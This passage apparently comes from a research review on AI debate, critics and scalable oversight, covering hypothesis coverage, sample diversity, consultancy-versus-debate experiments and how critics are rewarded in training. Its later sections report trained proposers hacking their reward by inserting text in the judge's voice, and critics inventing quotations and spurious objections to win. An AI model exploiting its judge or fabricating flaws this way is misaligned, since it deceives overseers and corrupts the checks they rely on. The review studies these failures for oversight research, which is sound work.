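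| What participants explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Cardinals and Cubs were plausible winners. The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining their victory made no significant difference.

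Hirt and Markman think that a plausible second explanation leads people to imagine further outcomes on their own. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) found some support for this in a follow-up with 228 students. The favourite was now a basketball team, the Portland Trail Blazers. Some students who explained a win by the Los Angeles Lakers also ranked the Sacramento Kings higher, although nobody had asked about the Kings. The effect appeared only in students with a low need for structure, meaning a weak preference for simple and settled views. If judges react like this, a critic's wrong suggestion could still lead them to the right one.

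Effects outside the laboratory may be smaller. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites abundant evidence from students and some positive results with managers and police officers. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered people's stated chance of reusing an overrated supplier from 73.5 to 68.2 percent but did not significantly change their rating of its service. The task also differs, since Hirt and Markman's participants wrote their own explanations, whereas a judge with an AI critic reads one the critic wrote.

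### From many samples to a short list

A developer can build an alternative-generating critic from an ordinary language model in five steps.

1. Run the model many times on the evidence and ask for a possible cause each time.
2. Merge duplicates, so that "the certificate ran out" and "expired TLS certificate" count as one hypothesis.
3. Drop hypotheses that the evidence contradicts. A power cut is out if the machines kept running. Intelligence analysts do this with a matrix of hypotheses and evidence.
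4. Rank the rest by prior times likelihood, as in Bayes' rule.
5. Show the judge a few from the top, each with a way to check it.

Ranking hypotheses by how often the model proposed them works poorly, even though the first step already provides the count. The count mostly reflects how familiar a cause is, and the engineer has already considered the familiar causes. In the outage, the certificate had the lowest prior and came first only because it fitted the evidence so well.

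Later steps can lose the right hypothesis but cannot add it, so everything depends on the sampling. Coverage is the chance that the list contains the right hypothesis. If each sample names it with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that all k samples miss it is (1 − p)^k, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, coverage is 64 percent if p is the same in every case, which is unlikely. Suppose each sample includes the right hypothesis with probability 0.1 in half of all cases and never in the other half. The average is still 0.05, but coverage with 20 samples falls to 44 percent.

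| Samples | p = 0.05 in every case | p = 0.1 in half of cases, 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 40 | 87% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

More samples soon stop helping in the second column. A developer who measures only the average p will overestimate coverage whenever p varies between cases, because extra samples add little in cases where the model was likely to succeed anyway and nothing in cases where it cannot succeed. Wen and colleagues' Qwen critic succeeded 1.1 percent of the time when both candidate answers were wrong. By the same reasoning, 20 independent attempts per case would succeed in at most 20 percent of such cases.

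To estimate coverage properly, a developer needs a set of past cases with known causes and should record p separately for each one. If p is zero for a case, the developer needs to try different evidence, a different prompt or a different model.

### How alike the samples are

Language models give most of their probability to a few ideas, so p can be very small for an unusual hypothesis. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar,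 with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, when asked for one for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired responses as a baseline, which had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs usually answer different requests, so their similarity would be low even if the model repeated itself on each request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) searched the original responses for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest. This also means that a program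 that removes duplicates by treating any two hypotheses above 0.8 as the same will sometimes delete a distinct one.

Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses. Many other comparisons were rare, such as a candle, which appeared in 2.3 percent. By the coverage formula, a random sample of 20 of these responses would include a candle only 37 percent of the time.

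Much of that tail came from 132 responses that offered several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 different metaphors, 26 appeared only in these responses. This suggests asking a critic to list different causes in one response, as well as sampling it repeatedly. The evidence is indirect, since most of these lists came from five of the 15 models.

Attempts to widen the range have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which lets the model choose less probable words when it is less confident about the next one, but 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach.

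The poet prompt more than tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of responses that the labelling model could not classify also roughly doubled, which makes the count less certain. A developer who checked only the embeddings would have concluded that the critic had many more ideas. Such prompts may raise p for hypotheses that the model already produces occasionally, but these results give little reason to think that they raise p above zero for hypotheses it never produces.

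Metaphors are an imperfect stand-in for diagnoses, because there is no single correct metaphor and the prompt contains no evidence to reason from. Neither study compared the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. A human colleague might well suggest the same three causes as the model.

### What weak alternatives cost

When the proposer is right, someone still has to read alternatives that are all wrong. Suppose a critic suggests five alternatives for each of 100 outages, the original diagnosis is wrong in ten, and coverage is 44 percent. At most four or five of the 500 suggestions will be correct. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each suggestion, checking them all takes 83 hours, or about 19 hours per corrected diagnosis. A critic can save much of this time by listing first the hypotheses that are quick to check, such as an expired certificate.

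Wrong alternatives can also reduce confidence in a right answer. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. Their example is the scientists who raised remote risks of recombinant DNA research and came to regret it when people in the public debate treated those risks as real. In the fault-tree study, students attributed 14 failures in 100 to causes outside the battery, fuel and engine branches when no other branch was named, and 47 when three more were. Naming those branches helped because they were common causes, but naming a far-fetched cause might also make it seem more likely. If the leak is the cause and the engineer gives each of five wrong alternatives a probability of 0.05, her confidence in the leak drops from 0.77 to 0.58.

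Hirt and colleagues observed both this effect and its reverse in their basketball experiment. Among students with a low need for structure, explaining a Lakers win lowered estimates for Portland below those of students who had explained nothing. But students who had to explain a win by the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently poor team, became more confident in Portland than students who had explained only a Portland win. A far-fetched alternative can strengthen a judge's belief in the first answer, presumably because it makes the other possibilities look weak. That would be harmful if the first answer is wrong and the critic has failed to find the right one.

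The length of the list may also matter. Hirt and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as inevitable. People who listed two ways a war could have ended differently showed less of the bias, while people who had to list ten showed more, apparently because they found the task hard and concluded that few real alternatives existed. A judge who receives ten hypotheses from an AI does not have to think of them herself, so the effect may not carry over. But she will still notice if the last seven are far-fetched, which is a reason for the AI to offer only the first three.

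## Whether a second answer or a criticism helps the judge more

A debate gives the judge both a case for a second answer and a criticism of the first. When judges do better with debate than with a single adviser, either part could be the reason. Developers need to know which part helps in order to decide what kind of critic to build.

The early experiments could not separate the effect of a second answer from the effect of criticism. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews three of them, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024). In these experiments judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. But moving from consultancy to debate simultaneously gave the judge a second advocate, more evidence and each side's replies to the other.

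Two later experiments tested the components of debate separately, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the judge answered questions about stories it could not read, and most of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer. In the other, the judge graded programs and puzzle solutions that it could see in full. The benefit there came from a critic that was not asked for its own answer, and a second answer did not reliably help.

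### Stories the judge could not read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories, keeping only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. For a question about why a family was travelling together, the two answers were that they were missionaries hoping to colonise new planets and that they wanted to make money. The advisers, small Llama 3 models, could read the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier judges' verdicts, saw only the advisers' arguments and the passages they quoted.

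Arnesen and colleagues compared four protocols on 433 questions. The accuracies are averages over several stages of the advisers' training.

| Protocol | What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, which is right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
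| Debate | Both cases, then a reply from each side | 77% |

Averaging helps because judges tend to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure of answer A after hearing A's advocate, and 70 percent sure of answer B after separately hearing B's advocate. Being 70 percent sure of B means being 30 percent sure of A, so the judge's average confidence in A is (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 percent, and the judge picks A, which had the stronger case. The tendency to agree cancels out if it is about equally strong for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues had already reduced this tendency by training the judge. Before that training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

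Showing the judge both cases together added another three points, presumably because the judge could compare them directly. Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate were therefore gained without any rebuttal.

Rebuttal may not explain the other two points either. The debaters had trained against an opponent, while the consultants had trained to persuade a judge unopposed. As training went on, the debaters quoted more of the story, and the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Part of debate's lead over double consultancy may come from this better evidence in the speeches. In a further test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, as after two-turn debates.

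The debate about the travelling family suggests why replies made so little difference. Each side accused the other of misreading a quotation. A judge that cannot read the story cannot check either accusation, so the accusations cancel out and the judge must decide from the original quotations.

Replies may matter more on harder questions. When an early version of the debate model could choose its own side, it picked the right answer on 66 percent of questions, and Arnesen and colleagues called those questions easy. Double consultancy scored 82.2 percent and debate 82.5 percent on easy questions, compared with 62.0 and 65.7 percent on hard ones. The advisers were also small models, and stronger ones might refute each other better.

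In every protocol, the question came with two possible answers, and the second consultant gave the judge evidence for one already listed. The experiment therefore measures how much hearing a second case helps the judge, but not how much it would help to suggest an answer that nobody had considered.

### Programs and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem and the proposer's complete answer, and the judge had to label the answer correct or incorrect. They used 976 tasks from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

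The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer unopposed. In debate, another copy of the proposer's model acted as critic and could agree or disagree.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts everything. F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

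Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70 percent. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", because it never rejects anything, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent, its two F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.73, and its macro-F1 is 0.81. The second judge is 15 points higher in accuracy but 40 points higher in macro-F1, so a gain in macro-F1 is not comparable with a gain of the same size in the reading experiment.

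The table shows the difference debate made for five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The last column gives the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
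| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Three pairings improved a lot, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two showed no significant change, although the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of less than three to five points.

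Some of debate's gain over consultancy on the larger Qwen pairing came from the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and the debate score hardly moved, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not rerun the puzzle pairings with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

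Rebuttals did not measurably improve the score. In a shorter protocol, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. On the three pairings that gained, the shorter protocol scored about the same as full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict under both on 94 to 99 percent of problems. On the smallest pairing, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving the score.

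"Rebuttal" means something different in this experiment than in the reading experiment, although the results sound alike. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, so they could attack only in the second turn, and removing the rebuttals from the reading debates removed all the criticism. Elasky and colleagues' critic had read the answer before it first spoke, so its opening was already an attack, and removing the rebuttals from the code and puzzle debates removed only the replies to criticism.

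### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues found that the judge-critic pairings that gained were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which both conditions held. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n nodes, whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. The proposer's program rejected requests where s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum could not be less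 than 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

In one case from the gpt-oss pairing, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input as a failure. The judge responded with a table of checks, in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0. The code had no such rule, as the judge could have seen by tracing its three lines. The judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

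To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share with such checking fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, it fell from 67 to 53 percent. The judges that gained from debate checked in at least 88 percent of cases under both protocols. No person verified these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for borderline cases to explain. That judge seems to have summarised what the critic said instead of doing its own checking.

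The other condition depends on how much better the critic is than the judge at classifying answers. The two critics that did not help had little or no lead. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its unaided judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Models are usually better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, but that advantage was not enough, since all five critics had it. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. A judge with a good critic can apparently do nearly as well as the critic, but nothing suggests that it ends up much better.

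Elasky and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B on the same code transcripts, so that judge and critic were the same model. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 and the debate score from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge detected on its own much of what the critic had provided to the smaller one.

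A judge much weaker than the critic has the most to gain from criticism, but in these experiments the weakest judges were also the least likely to check it. The evidence is limited. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiments cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. The three pairings that gained also contained the most capable models. Still, a developer can test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic, by comparing the critic with the unaided judge on one labelled sample and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

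### When an objection is also an alternative

Elasky and colleagues meant their critic only to find errors, but on the puzzles it also proposed alternative hypotheses. Some useful objections pointed to an inconsistency in the proposer's grid, while others offered a different rule, which the judge could test against the example pairs. The scores do not distinguish the two kinds of objection.

The judges' mistakes show why a different rule would be valuable. In at least 89 percent of the puzzle errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it. Critics that endorsed a wrong answer had also accepted the proposer's way of seeing the problem in 85 to 100 percent of the cases reviewed. A judge or critic that has adopted the wrong rule can check every cell carefully and find nothing wrong.

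In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of four blocks, two exact copies of the input and two mirror images. With no critic, the judge confirmed that the grid fitted this description and accepted it, without testing the description on an example pair that contradicted it. In the debate, the critic objected to the repeated copy and then dropped the point. The judge returned to it, found that each example output contained the input only once, and rejected the answer. Here an objection was enough to make the judge question the rule, although nobody had yet supplied the correct rule.

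The code results are a purer measure of error-finding, since a useful objection to a program is usually an input on which it fails. They also show the main drawback of error-finding, which is that critics sometimes reject correct answers. Code critics rejected correct programs in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of all cases, compared with 0.8 to 1.7 percent for correct answers on the puzzles. These critics often traced the program incorrectly, and an incorrect trace looks convincing to a judge that does not run the program.

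### A second consultant in place of the critic

A debate also uses more computing power than a single consultancy, and the extra computing alone might improve the verdicts. To test this, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant on the two Qwen pairings. Two copies of the same model each wrote and defended a program without seeing the other's.

| Pairing | Macro-F1 with one consultant | With two | p-value |
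|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge | 0.695 | 0.717 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B as judge | 0.694 | 0.638 | 0.003 |

On the larger pairing, the second consultant's gain could easily be chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +5.6 points, well below the critic's gain of 14. On the smaller pairing, the second consultant made the verdicts significantly worse, but the critic had not helped there either. The finding that a critic beats a second consultant therefore comes from one pairing and one kind of task, in a test that Elasky and colleagues call preliminary.

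Even so, a second case helped the judge in the reading experiment, but here it made little difference or did harm. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Most obviously, the judge in the reading task could not see the story, so a second consultant's quotations gave it new evidence. The judge in the coding task could already see everything it needed, and a second program gave it no evidence about whether the first one worked. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, too, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could read the passage.

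Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly test this explanation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used difficult multiple-choice exam questions that the judge could read in full. They had two different models act as consultants and kept only the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. Weak judges scored 19.6 percent alone, 57.0 percent after reading two independent arguments and 49.2 percent after a debate.

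Most of the improvement over 19.6 percent comes from the way the cases were chosen. If one of two proposed answers is always right, a judge that picks between them at random will score 50 percent. The independent arguments added about seven points to that, and always trusting the better consultant would have scored 64.6 percent. So a second argument may still help when nothing is hidden, but probably not much, and the experiment can't measure how much without a single-consultant baseline. Debate between the consultants seems to have hurt, since it scored below the independent arguments in eight of twelve comparisons.

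Jiang and colleagues reached a higher accuracy, 62.1 percent, with a protocol that let consultants change their minds. The consultants agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in all but two of those cases. The protocol raises accuracy by moving the decision from the judge to the consultants, which is poor oversight if the consultants might mislead the judge.

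The answers also came from different sources. Each reading question had two listed answers, exactly one of them right, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. On the programming tasks, the two answers were separate attempts by Qwen3.5-122B, so both could be right or both wrong. The model solved about 74 percent of these tasks. If its two attempts at each task failed independently, both would be right 54 percent of the time, both would be wrong 7 percent of the time, and exactly one would be right 39 percent of the time. Two copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems, so the last figure is probably too high. In most cases, then, the second consultant's program was right when the first was right and wrong when the first was wrong.

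The judges also had different tasks, since the reading judge chose between two answers and the code judge graded each program separately. A judge that accepts answers too readily can still choose well between two, because this bias applies to both and cancels out, as in the averaging example. When the judge grades each answer separately, the bias doesn't cancel, and a second persuasive consultant gives it another chance to accept a bad program.

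Finally, both experiments used copies of one model as the two consultants. This mattered less for the stories, because the researchers assigned the copies opposite answers, so they had to disagree. The code consultants chose their own answers, and a different model might have offered a better alternative. But the critic was also a copy of the proposer, and it still helped. The models in these experiments solved 60 to 74 percent of problems and classified 76 to 91 percent of answers correctly, so a model that writes a wrong program can often classify it as wrong. Using copies of one model seems to limit a second answer more than it limits a criticism.

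The judge's job and the source of the answers probably explain most of the contrast, including why a second case should help when exactly one of two answers is right and why it may be useless when the judge grades answers one by one. Hidden evidence probably made the effect larger in the reading experiment. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A cleaner experiment would keep the problems, models and judge fixed, and add a critique, a rival answer from a different model, or both to the proposer's answer.

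### Human judges

Several experiments with people compare one-sided with two-sided argument. They suggest when hearing another side helps a person, but they do not separate the effect of a second case from the effect of criticism.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. They questioned either one AI adviser that was right half the time (consultancy) or two that argued against each other (debate). Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Final accuracy was higher with debate by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and by a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

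Hearing a second side seems mainly to have protected people from being talked out of right answers. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3 percent of the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the debate group and changed little in the consultancy group, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started ten points lower, below chance, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean.

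Debate helped AI judges less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The commercial models started with at least 84 percent accuracy and had little room to improve. Gemma's fall is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the weakest judges did not use the arguments well, although Carro and colleagues did not test that explanation.

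The value of seeing arguments for a second answer also depends on how often the model is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time, and chose questions that it answered correctly in three cases out of four. Everyone could question the model, but half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. That half moved less towards the model's own answer and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75 percent.

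The improvement on the model's mistakes comes from an exploratory analysis of 2023 models, but the reasoning behind it applies more generally. A case for the other answer can correct the judge only when the first answer is wrong, and it may mislead the judge when the first answer is right. An experiment in which the consultant is wrong half the time has twice as many chances for correction as one in which it is wrong a quarter of the time. Such an experiment may therefore overstate how much a case for the other answer would help when the AI is mostly reliable.

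### When the right answer is missing

None of the studies discussed here tests a critic that looks for overlooked hypotheses on an open question. The reading experiment listed both answers. The programming tasks allowed many solutions, but the judge only had to grade the ones it received. The second consultant in those tasks had not read the first answer, so it was not looking for anything the first had missed.

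A suitable experiment would record both whether the judge rejects a wrong answer and whether it reaches the right one. When the judge chooses between two listed answers, these are the same, because rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. Elasky and colleagues measured only rejection, which suits a program that must pass its tests. Reaching the right answer matters more for a diagnosis, because an engineer who correctly rejects a memory leak as the cause of an outage still has a broken service.

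The experiment would also need cases in which the first answer was right, because an alternative can do harm there. Suppose the first diagnosis is wrong in a share b of cases. The critic's list contains the true cause in a share c of those, and the judge then adopts it with probability a. When the first diagnosis is right, the judge abandons it for one of the critic's suggestions with probability d. The change in the share of correct diagnoses is

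b × c × a − (1 − b) × d.

If b is 0.10, c is 0.44 and a is 0.7, the critic corrects about three diagnoses in 100. That benefit disappears if the judge gives up 3.4 percent of its correct diagnoses. The experiments on error-finding critics roughly indicate how often judges reject right answers, but nobody has measured a or d for a critic that proposes new explanations.

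## How each kind of critic can be rewarded in training

The critics that helped judges with programs and puzzles only had a prompt to follow. A developer who trains a critic also has to choose what to reward, and that choice may determine whether the critic learns to find errors or to generate alternatives.

### The case for a single reward

The zero-sum reward that Irving and colleagues proposed for debate can train a critic both to find errors and to suggest alternatives, if the proposer has to defend the claim that its answer is the best. Let v(x) be the quality of answer x. "x is the best answer" means that v(y) ≤ v(x) for every other answer y, so a critic can refute it by naming one y with a higher value. In the holiday example, a critic that answers "Bali" to the claim that Alaska is the best choice suggests an alternative and, if Bali is better, also shows that the claim is wrong.

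Likewise, the diagnosis "The memory leak is the most probable cause" is false if an expired certificate is more probable. If the critic gets a single reward for winning, the developer doesn't have to decide how many objections a new hypothesis is worth, and the critic can raise objections or propose a hypothesis, whichever suits the case. But if the proposer says only that a leak could have caused the failures, naming the certificate doesn't refute the claim.

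The argument against a shared reward is that a critic rewarded for winning will learn the easiest way to win, which may always be to point at a local fault. In the earlier example, where the first diagnosis is wrong in 10 percent of cases, proposing alternatives wins about 3 percent of all cases. Suppose the critic can also find something to complain about in any report, and the judge rejects one report in five as a result, whether or not the report is wrong. Complaining then wins 20 percent of all cases. Among the wrong reports alone, alternatives would win about 30 percent of the time and complaints 20 percent, so a critic that could recognise a wrong report would do better to propose an alternative to it, but a critic that couldn't would learn to complain about every report.

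The evidence on this argument is indirect. Elasky and colleagues' puzzle critics, which had no such training, sometimes proposed a different rule although their job was to find errors. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics settled on two local strategies. They pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, or they quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This matches the argument's prediction, but the critics had been prompted to give a single decisive error, so they were not free to choose between finding errors and proposing alternatives.

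### Paying the critic in votes

In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the proposer and critic split the judge's votes. They compared this with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the proposer's solution with no critic. In the other, the judge was replaced by a program that compared the final answer with the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling on what the model could learn.

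| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 0.45.

This figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of their statistics.

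The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Without one, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent, and was doing so in about 90 percent of cases by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That matters because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

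Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

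A judge that accepts 65 of 70 right answers and 10 of 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.63. If the proposer learns to make wrong answers more convincing, the same judge might accept 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.93, but the coefficient would drop to 0.25. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

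Showing the judge a second answer instead of a criticism did not make the judge harder to exploit. In a preliminary run, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a correct one. But the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The same model wrote both solutions, and neither included a criticism of the other.

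The critic's prompt made no lasting difference. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when those told to confirm correct solutions nitpicked in the same way as those given the more hostile prompt. A developer who wants a critic to propose alternatives probably can't get this from a prompt either, if the critic is still rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution.

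### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can also raise its reward by exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues say in their own commentary on the work that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

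A critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. The judge may then miss the error, and the proposer learns that such errors go unpenalized. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and would prefer a restraint that does not also shorten honest explanations.

Critics behaved worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, although the proposer copied the critic's use of capital letters.

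Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a critic that lies because they discard it after training. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they care only whether the proposer's first answer is right. This reasoning does not apply to a critic that advises an engineer during an outage, because she loses time on every flaw it invents.

An obvious remedy is to base the critic's reward on the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tried two such rewards on problems with known answers, keeping the proposer's model fixed. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge seldom changed its verdict. The model could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones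 but had difficulty convincing the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic must classify answers better than the judge does, but training may meet this condition without producing a persuasive critic.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a more worrying result. It used a similar design with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Qwen model's ability to solve and judge most of the problems before training. Its reasoning had to be limited to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to make the problems harder for it.

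These experiments leave open whether a critic needs training at all. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment examined this with a cheaper stand-in for training called best-of-n, in which a model writes n versions and the program keeps the one that scores best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, about 52,500 texts at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker model scored the results. If N versions are ranked from worst to best, best-of-n picks the one with rank i with probability

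(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n.

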